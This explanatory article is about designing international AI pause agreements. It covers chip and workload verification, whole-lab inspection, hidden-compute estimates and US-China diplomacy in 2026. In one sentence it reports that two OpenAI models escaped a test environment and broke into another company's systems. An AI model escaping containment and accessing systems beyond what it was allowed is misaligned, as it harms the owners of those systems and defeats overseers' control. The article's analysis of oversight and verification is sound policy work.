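# Designing international pause agreements under different verification and covert-project conditions

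## What a pause agreement has to settle

Under an international pause agreement on artificial intelligence, states would hold back the development of the most capable AI systems and check that the other parties were doing the same. A pause can be a halt, during which nobody may develop more capable general AI, or a slowdown to an agreed pace. No such agreement is in force. Researchers have drafted versions, mostly in 2025 and 2026, and the two most detailed drafts differ on how long the restraint should last and whether AI research should stop or continue in public.

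The case for a pause starts from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work, and of AI systems soon doing much of the research that produces their successors. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement warning that automated research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, and they think developers are not on track to make such systems reliably share human aims before building them. They believe this could plausibly lead to human extinction, and that even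 a 10% chance of it would be unacceptable. They add that a halt would help against misuse, mass unemployment and military instability, so a government could want one without accepting the argument about extinction.

Others want the option of a pause but are not sure they would use it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour preparing for a slowdown of automated AI research, including the technology to verify one. They are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulate clumsily.

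A country that pauses alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together but no one else did, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. President Trump, quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, claimed in September 2026 that the American lead was larger, at least a year and maybe a year and a half. Even that lead is far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think it might take to solve the safety problems.

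A long pause therefore has to bind competitors, and each party then has to worry that another is running a covert project, meaning AI development hidden in breach of the agreement. This worry is greater during a pause than in ordinary competition, because a secret programme that would fall far behind in an open race can take the lead when the parties that comply have stopped. Verification, the ways one party checks that another is complying, is meant to deter such projects.

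### Three choices and two conditions

Negotiators would have to decide when the pause would end. They could set a date or a condition, such as good evidence that developers can control stronger systems.

They would also have to agree on transparency, meaning how much each side reveals to the other. This could range from sharing a list of declared data centres, the ones a party reports and opens to checks, to publishing AI research. Openness about chips makes cheating easier to spot, but a covert project can read published research too. The leaked share is the fraction of the permitted projects' progress that a covert project can obtain and use, and much of the disagreement over transparency comes from different guesses about its size.

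A pause agreement also has to settle when development resumes, how fast it proceeds, and who decides. These questions arise on the first day of a slowdown, because the permitted pace is already a schedule for reaching more capable systems. The parties to a halt can wait a while to answer them, though leaving them open can cause problems as the halt nears its end. Without a schedule that the parties trust, the agreement may break down, meaning that it collapses or is seriously weakened, and the parties may race again.

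Sensible answers to these questions depend on two conditions that negotiators can influence but not fully control. The first is verification capacity, meaning which limits inspectors can confirm and how long it takes to build the means to confirm them. The second is how large a covert project could grow and how long it would survive before the other parties found and stopped it. A larger covert project has a shorter breakout time, which is the time a violator would need to get from permitted capabilities to dangerous ones.

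Suppose two states agree to a five-year halt, and one of them starts violating it on the first day, using chips it managed to hide. If the violator needs eight years to reach dangerous capabilities, the halt ends three years before it gets there, so the honest state has run little risk. If the violator has hidden four times as many chips, and we crudely assume that progress is proportional to chips, it would need only two years. For the last three years of the halt, it could then hold a dangerous system that nobody else has.

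The parties could respond by cutting the halt to less than two years. They could switch to a slowdown, so that the permitted projects stay ahead of the hidden one. Or they could keep the five-year halt and spend heavily on inspection until they were confident of finding a hidden project in its first year. A different estimate of hidden chips made the original length a bad choice, even though the danger of AI was the same in both cases.

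### Chips, algorithms, data and weights

Developers use a very large number of specialised chips to train a modern AI system. Training also requires algorithms, which are the methods for building and training the model, and data, such as text, computer code and worked solutions to problems. It produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Developers also need chips to run the model and to try out new ideas. Compute is the computing power used for all of these purposes.

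Chips are the easiest of these to count. They are expensive, specialized physical objects, and frontier development takes thousands of them and a great deal of electricity to run them. A few companies control the main steps in making them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory onwards. Scher and colleagues base their verification scheme on these facts, although it is harder to find chips that have already been sold and scattered than to track new ones.

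Algorithms are at the other extreme, because an improved training method may fit in a few pages or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models since, and other companies built on it freely. Inspectors cannot count such ideas or take them back. Data is almost as portable, though its size makes it somewhat slower to move.

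Weights are also easy to copy, but a developer can at least guard them, because they are stored in particular files on particular machines. A model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. Anyone who copies the files has the model without paying to train it, though running it at scale still takes chips.

This difference between chips and ideas creates a problem for any agreement that limits only compute. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that give more capability from the same compute, continues unless something stops it, so a fixed limit becomes looser over time. If methods improved threefold each year, a training run at the legal limit two years after signing would match one that used nine times as much compute on the day of signing. Scher and colleagues accept this, and it is one reason their draft restricts research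 as well as chips.

Analysts measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. They measure hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, so a chip that does twice as many operations a second counts as two. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they pass data to one another, but it lets analysts add up American and Chinese chips of several generations.

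The two units connect through time. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds

on a single chip, which is about 29,000 days. A thousand H100s would finish in a month, and ten thousand in three days.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller ones. The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. By the arithmetic above, enforcing that limit means detecting a cluster of a thousand chips that runs for a month. Such a cluster is far smaller than the data centres where companies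 train their leading models.

### Two detailed proposals

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, proposes a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap training runs, monitor AI chips and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues believe this would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but concede that the political will does not exist.

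The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that previously wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes a verified slowdown between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The group's launch post called it "a recommendation, not a prediction", so its dates show what the group would aim for and aren't evidence that governments will follow the plan.

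The two camps disagree less than their labels suggest. Plan S, a sketch of a longer stop, comes from the same people as Plan A, and one of them told a reader in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post that Plan S might even be the better plan.

### The politics in late 2026

Support for having the option to pause grew quickly inside the industry during 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that both companies welcomed the idea of pacing development.

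The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a call to prepare, and that people could sign it without wanting anyone to slow down yet.

In September Amodei made a more direct appeal to pace frontier AI development. According to the Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed it, while those of Meta and Nvidia resisted. Amodei paired the appeal with tighter export controls, meant to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible, and China's Foreign Ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. The article attributes this response to the fact that a slowdown binding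 both countries would freeze the race while America is ahead, just as China's faster growth in electricity supply begins to matter. Trump said that month that China wanted to stop American progress because America was leading. Each government can thus see a pause as favoring the other, which makes its length harder to negotiate.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and again in Shenzhen on November 19. At the Washington summit, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither step limits development. CBS News reported that Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes"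 and would rather not open up its AI work to China while it was ahead. A pause that relied on counting chips would require more openness from both sides.

The Shenzhen talks produced warmer statements but less written text. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI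 safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. His position is compatible with a pause but does not commit China to anything. At the same gathering, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader request on November 23, calling on member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within the next year, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Such a framework could one day include a pause, but Guterres did not call for one. The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, may have their next opportunity for talks sooner, since Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

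## Which limits can be verified, and how soon

States that sign a pause can rely only on limits they can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this checking into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computing follows the rules, and that the country isn't doing more computing than it declares. Finding undeclared sites largely requires tracing chips. At declared sites, inspectors know where the chips are but have difficulty determining what they are doing.

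With little more than a power meter, inspectors can tell whether a cluster is running. With extra equipment, they might be able to tell that it is only answering users' questions, and with enough access they could tell which experiment it is running and why. A rule is useful only if inspectors can check whether it is being followed, so if they can see only whether chips are on or off, the rule they can enforce is that chips stay off. A slowdown depends on much more detailed checks, and most of the disagreement about readiness is about those checks.

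### Counting chips and switching them off

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, check the number of chips against the owner's declaration and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unseen. They could meter a cluster's electricity to confirm that it was off, since a thousand H100s and the equipment around them draw more than a megawatt. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, also lists the amount and location of compute among the things states can verify today or in the near future.

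These checks can support the bluntest kind of halt, in which every chip above an agreed number stays off, but not a limit on the size of training runs. A running chip looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could distinguish the two if a state tried to disguise one as the other.

Although the inspections are cheap, complying with the rule is expensive. If an H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour, switching off a million of them costs about $48 million a day in lost use, or $17.5 billion a year. Hospitals, software firms and other users would also lose the services they got from those chips. A government might accept this for a few weeks in an emergency, but would find it much harder to accept for a decade.

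Chips could also report their own positions, which would reduce the number of visits needed. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each answer shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key. Most chips already in use would need better protection against tampering before a rival government could trust their answers.

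### Running approved models and training nothing

Most people who use AI only send text to a trained model and get text back, which developers call inference. If inspectors could confirm that a data centre did only inference, on models from an approved list, a halt could stop new development and leave existing services running. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a halt of this kind. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo Design, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment, gives inference-only use as its first example of a claim that countries should be able to prove.

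One way to check that a data centre is running inference and not large-scale training is to use the difference in how much data the chips exchange. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly send one another updates to its weights. Inference needs much less traffic, mostly prompts coming in and answers going out. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into small groups of chips, for example 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else.

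Suppose the slow connection carries 10 megabytes a second. That is enough for more than a million words of text every second. But a full set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds,

or about 28 hours. Training runs exchange corrections many thousands of times, so a run spread over several groups would take decades by ordinary methods.

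Inspectors wouldn't have to read any code to enforce an interconnect limit, and Scher and Thiergart believe minor changes to existing technology would be enough. They calculated their suggested limits. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments meant to test the idea on AI chips.

Violators could get around limits on communication between chips by using methods in which groups of chips train separately and compare results only occasionally. Researchers have already developed such methods, and a treaty that restricted communication would give violators a strong reason to improve them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* adds that the limits might do little against reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, because much of that work is inference. A slow connection also doesn't show which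 model is running, so inspectors need some way to compare the model's behaviour or weights with the approved list.

An inference-only rule is harder to check than it first appears, but still easier than a rule that permits some training. Any evidence of training is evidence that an inference-only rule has been violated. If some training is allowed, inspectors have to work out what the developer is training and how.

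### Inspectors inside AI companies

Two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, have proposed getting that information from people and office records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres and question employees. They could also read, but not alter, internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use.

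Much of this material already exists. AI companies save the logs of their experiments, and according to Choussat and Khoja, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. A company would mainly have to let inspectors read its systems. There would be too much for people to read, so inspectors would direct AI agents to search it and report anything suspicious. The proposal allows for using either the company's own agents or outside ones. Outside agents seem much safer, since a company that wanted to hide something could interfere with its own.

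This information is enough to enforce quite detailed rules. To prevent AI systems from rapidly improving their successors without human direction, inspectors could start by checking whether the jobs that used the most compute were research into stronger capabilities. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised or stop them from launching training runs. Governments could also restrict post-training, the stage in which developers train a model in particular skills after it has learned from a huge body of text. They might allow post-training that makes models harder to misuse or better at medicine, but forbid it for general improvements.

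Choussat and Khoja say that all of this needs no new invention and would cost little, though they don't give a figure. Their precedent is nuclear arms control. American and Russian inspectors entered each other's bases and counted warheads for more than two decades, mainly under the START treaty of 1991 and New START, which took effect in 2011. These treaties show that hostile powers can accept inspectors at their most sensitive sites.

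But New START is a better precedent for counting chips than for inspecting whole labs. Under the treaty, the host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing how they were built. Inspectors in an AI company would see the equivalent of the blueprints. The treaty's later history also shows the risk of relying on access. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023 and that the treaty expired in 2026.

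Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, raised a different doubt, about government auditors in general, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded a week before the whole-lab proposal appeared. If auditors come once a month, he said, a company can do what it likes between visits. If they stay permanently, they may be too few, or may lack the expertise to notice that a project described as harmless safety research is making a model more capable. Whole-lab inspection largely solves the problem of gaps between visits, because the inspectors would be there all the time and could read the logs, but it doesn't ensure that there are enough of them or that they have the expertise. The more a rule depends on the purpose of an experiment, the more it depends on the inspector's judgement, and the two governments will sometimes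 judge differently.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, consider staff interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple and among the methods closest to ready. But they caution that how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government could staff a secret project with people it trusted and keep it away from the company that the inspectors visit. Choussat and Khoja would therefore compare the compute at inspected sites with chip makers' production and sales records, which means that even the most intrusive inspection still depends on an accurate count of chips.

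### Checking workloads without exposing secrets

A fourth approach would let inspectors confirm what a computation was without reading the code or the customers' data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya, presents a draft design for one such system. In this design, small devices called network taps copy the traffic on the cables between computers. Each tap turns the traffic into a hash, a short string of digits that works as a fingerprint because any change to the data changes the hash. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.

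Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random. For each one, the owner has to feed the original data into a sealed set of computers, which checks that the data matches the hash, reruns the job and compares the result. The sealed computers release only an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the job complied. The owner can't alter the records after learning which jobs the inspectors chose, because the altered data would no longer match the hash.

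Neither government would trust a chip that the other had made, and checking an advanced chip for hidden functions is very difficult. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose having several devices from different suppliers do the same calculation and comparing their results. They apply this method to all data that enters or leaves a data centre.

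Random sampling keeps the cost down. Suppose the inspectors re-run one job in a thousand, and a violation takes 5,000 illicit jobs. The chance that they miss every one is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or under 1%. A violator who wants to stay hidden has to escape every time, while the inspectors need to succeed only once. This assumes that every illicit job leaves a hash and that the re-run exposes it, so the taps have to cover all the cables and guards have to stop people from tampering with them.

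A failed check also doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest job in a million failed the check because of a hardware fault, there would be several false alarms daily. Treating each as a breach would soon wreck the agreement, and dismissing them all would let a cheater blame violations on faulty hardware. The draft calls for the parties to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, with the owner revealing more at each stage until the cause is clear.

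Enforcing any limit on the size of training runs also requires careful records of how chips are used. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre records its jobs and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Reaching MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 700,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s supplies 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and 1% of that is 720,000. Inspectors could therefore account for 99% of the work at this one site and still miss a prohibited training run every month.

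Cankaya thinks such totals are also not enough for a slowdown. They show how many FLOP went into a model, or how a data centre divides its time between training and inference, but give little evidence of whether a developer followed rules on how to train, test or use the model. In the draft, Cankaya therefore aims to identify each workload. An agreement could then require developers to register every model during training, or to deploy a new model only after it passes agreed tests. Developers could keep improving their systems within those limits. The design still has gaps. One reader of the draft asked whether it would rule out training across several data centres, since data leaving one site might be going to an unmonitored computer. The reader suggested matching the hashes of what leaves one site with those of what arrives at the other.

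Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on similar equipment. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and later the equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Even at nearly $10 billion, the initial hardware would cost less than idling a million chips for a year at the rental price assumed above. That is a good reason to develop the technology early, whichever kind of pause a government prefers.

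### Why research is harder to check than chips

All four approaches work best on activities that occupy many chips for a long time. Research often doesn't need that much computing, since researchers may be able to test a new training method on a small cluster before anyone tries it at scale. To show that a country has stopped such work, inspectors have to establish that none of thousands of people are still doing it.

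Scher and colleagues would nonetheless forbid work that makes AI systems more capable or more efficient, along with work that would undermine verification. They have not yet defined this work precisely enough for a ban to be enforced. This is a serious gap because many ordinary activities are borderline cases. For example, an engineer who makes a chatbot cheaper to run may also have made the next model cheaper to train.

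One part of the plan would enforce the research ban through checks on computing. Developers would have to submit the code for monitored training runs, those above 10²² FLOP, and inspectors, probably using automated tools, would confirm that it used only methods from an approved list. The list would start with all the major known techniques. A researcher could then test a new idea at scale on monitored chips only by revealing it. Runs below the threshold would not be checked this way, and by the arithmetic used earlier for larger runs, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach it. Runs on unmonitored chips would not be checked at any size.

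The draft also proposes embedding auditors in organisations that used to do frontier research. If a company such as OpenAI turned to building products with existing models, a few American and Chinese auditors would stay there to confirm that it had stopped developing stronger ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. The job looks more manageable if only a few people are critical to frontier development. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that the critical group probably numbers in the hundreds. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a government might recruit some of them for a secret project.

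Automating research would make staff-based checks weaker and workload checks more valuable. When people do the research, auditors can interview a few hundred researchers, and one of them may decide to report a violation. If AI agents do it instead, fewer people know about the work and can report it. But the agents run on chips and leave logs, so inspectors can monitor research that once took place in people's heads. An agreement that relied on embedded auditors at the start might therefore need to shift towards technical checks within a few years.

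### Does a deal have to wait for better technology?

Published timetables range from "now" to five years, partly because they describe different tasks. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states couldn't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme involves special monitoring hardware and a data centre, vetted by both sides, where they could check confidential computations.

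They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that an agreement would have to cover AI used by armies and intelligence agencies without exposing state secrets. A pause without that last requirement might be verifiable sooner.

*Introducing Plan A* is much more optimistic, estimating that the technology to monitor declared data centres would take one to two years to prepare. The estimate is shorter partly because Plan A makes frontier research public, so the monitoring equipment has fewer secrets to protect. Scher and Thiergart partly support this estimate. They think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they also say that the vast majority of the methods they examined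 need years of research first. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they expect that a determined state could get around the hardware-based checks until that research makes substantial progress.

Plan A's equipment is not ready yet. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that is building a test version of one of the taps, Amodo Design reviewed the 17 pieces of engineering that the approach needs and rated only four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. Government funding could speed up the work, but the estimate of one to two years seems to assume a well-funded effort and to count from the day the money arrives.

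Choussat and Khoja think a slowdown shouldn't wait for any of this. Sceptics argue that no government would accept monitoring that leaked its companies' secrets, and that the tools to prevent leaks can't yet withstand a hostile state. Choussat and Khoja reply that rival states can steal most of these secrets anyway, so letting inspectors in would change less than it seems. Scher and Thiergart agree at least on the technical point, finding that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

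This case is persuasive technically, because inspectors with full access to a company could learn far more than they could from today's devices, but it is weaker politically. A spy has to work to steal secrets and gets only some of them, whereas an inspector would be entitled to see everything. Trump's reluctance in September to open up American AI work to China applies directly to whole-lab inspection. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read the logs at its military data centres, and a slowdown that exempted those centres would leave each side guessing about the most worrying projects.

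Better technology would therefore mainly make a detailed agreement easier to accept politically. In a sudden crisis, the United States and China could count chips and verify a shutdown with methods they already have. If they wanted a slowdown instead, they would have to let inspectors into their companies, perhaps for several years, while engineers finished equipment that could replace some of the inspectors. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures now.

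## How much computing power could stay hidden

Monitoring equipment at a declared data centre cannot detect chips that never arrive there. Before signing, each party therefore needs to estimate how many chips another could hide, because that number largely determines how fast a covert project could advance.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping owners from misusing monitored chips, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third task to fail first. The first two stay manageable even if a violation comes to need far fewer chips than today, because in the worst case inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site and governments can stop the few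 factories that make advanced chips. But inspectors can't shut down a hidden site until someone finds it. Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight published proposals and found that these paid more attention to monitored sites than to the search for hidden chips.

### Where hidden chips would come from

A government could set aside chips that are already in the country, smuggle in more, or produce some without declaring them.

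Setting chips aside before an agreement takes effect is probably the easiest way to hide computing power, because owners don't yet have a duty to tell a foreign government where their chips are. Negotiations also give everyone advance warning. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* models a Chinese effort that starts a year before the deal. Negotiators could make such an effort harder by demanding delivery records for the previous few years as well as a list of chips on the day of signing. Some of the work doesn't require a deal. IFP recommends that the US export-control bureau track sales of American chips, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help.

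Smugglers buy chips through third parties, so the seller's records show the wrong customer. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes a Houston businessman and his company who pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme that used falsified shipping papers. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Private profit drives much of this trade, but a state can also support it. *China’s spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal* reports that, according to officials, China's Ministry of State Security had set up a team to help Chinese firms acquire or smuggle chips.

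Secret production is much harder. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert factory for frontier chips today or in the next few years. Underreporting by a known factory is a more realistic worry, especially in China. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). No foreign company has sales records for Huawei's chips, so until inspectors enter the factories, other governments have to rely on outside estimates of output.

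Cheating gets much harder once inspectors are in the factories. MIRI suggests that they install cameras, count components at several stages of production and confirm that defective parts are destroyed. It expects such a programme to locate the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. If that is right, most of the danger lies at the start of the agreement, because the hidden stock is largest on the first day and shrinks as the violator loses chips it can't replace.

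The tracking would have to be very good, though. If factories produced 50 million H100-equivalents a year and 0.1% went missing, a covert project could gain 50,000 a year. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each government tracks chips correctly, and they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's work.

### What inspectors could see from outside

How easily a site can be found depends heavily on its size. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and gives off the same amount of heat. It could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a 2,000-square-metre building with an array of them looks unusual in a satellite picture.

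The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like the equipment on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. An entire installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures would still show an ordinary building.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that undisguised data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence is a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognise data centres. The classifier caught every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on this one analysis. An intelligence agency might well detect smaller sites than outsiders already can, but the analysis doesn't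 establish how much smaller.

Electricity records have the same limitation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors making 25 visits a week could cover 1,325 sites in about a year, but 30,000 would take 23 years. These figures include only known data centres. A disguised site with 100 H100-equivalents would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers.

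Deliberate concealment makes detection even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten find that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think it would be difficult to hide 100,000, which would draw about 100 megawatts. They say concealment hasn't been studied enough. Their finding means nobody can yet guarantee that inspectors would detect such a site, but it doesn't show that one would stay hidden for long.

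These detection limits can be compared with the training limits that negotiators might choose. Using the same assumptions as before about chip speed, 10,000 H100s running for a year perform

4 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is more than a hundred times MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so satellites alone can't enforce that limit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) both set the prohibition at 10²⁷ FLOP. A site of 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach that. A strict ceiling makes the agreement depend on tracing individual chips through records. MIRI's draft relies on such records and starts monitoring at clusters of 16 H100s. MIRI revised its registration rule in 2026.

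### What sales records can account for

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, identified the owners of 15.7 million, and located only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. Their "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI also says that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents make up about a quarter of the world's total.

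Epoch AI's 15% covers only very large data centres that it could find through public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. Inspectors with a legal right to ask owners where their chips are would locate far more. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and they have no reason to hide where most of it is.

The 4.5 million without a named owner are more worrying. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China as a whole, without dividing them among companies, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

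The bound is soft, because a government could also take chips from a company that everyone knows owns them. Still, knowing the owner helps even when the location is unknown. If a company bought 50,000 chips and can show inspectors only 40,000, it has to explain the difference, and the other parties have a reason to look for the other 10,000.

### Estimates of the hidden stock

The MIRI researcher who discussed covert projects wrote that nobody knows how many chips would escape monitoring, then guessed 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents without giving a model to support the range. The guess covers both chips hidden before the agreement and less suitable hardware, such as gaming chips bought in bulk and modified.

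In its supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the US government carries out Plan A's policies competently. A reader quoted the supplement in the comments on the group's July 2026 list of further research.

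Other figures given for the same plan differ because they measure different things. The scenario's deal comes in 2029, when the group expects the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The same reader gave the median as 1.5 million, which would be 0.75% of the total. A reply in the comments explained that this figure comes before accounting for detection, so it describes what China might manage to divert. In the version of the scenario that includes a covert project, the project has about 500,000, or 0.25%. Both figures lie within the interval, but the 500,000 is an assumption about what a surviving project works with, not the group's central estimate of what China could take. It seems reasonable for a state that fears discovery, since a smaller hoard is easier to keep secret.

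*Introducing Plan A* uses a rounder figure, with the two governments tracing 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would be 3 million H100-equivalents in 2029. This is slightly above the top of the group's interval, so it is better used as a cautious planning figure than as a best guess. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. That estimate describes where chips are now, when hardly anyone has a reason to hide them from inspectors.

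The AI Futures Project estimates a larger absolute number of hidden chips than MIRI does, mainly because it applies a similar share to a date when the world would have ten times as many chips. MIRI's guess is 0.05% to 2.5% of a world stock of 20 million chips, and the AI Futures Project's interval, as a share, falls well within that range.

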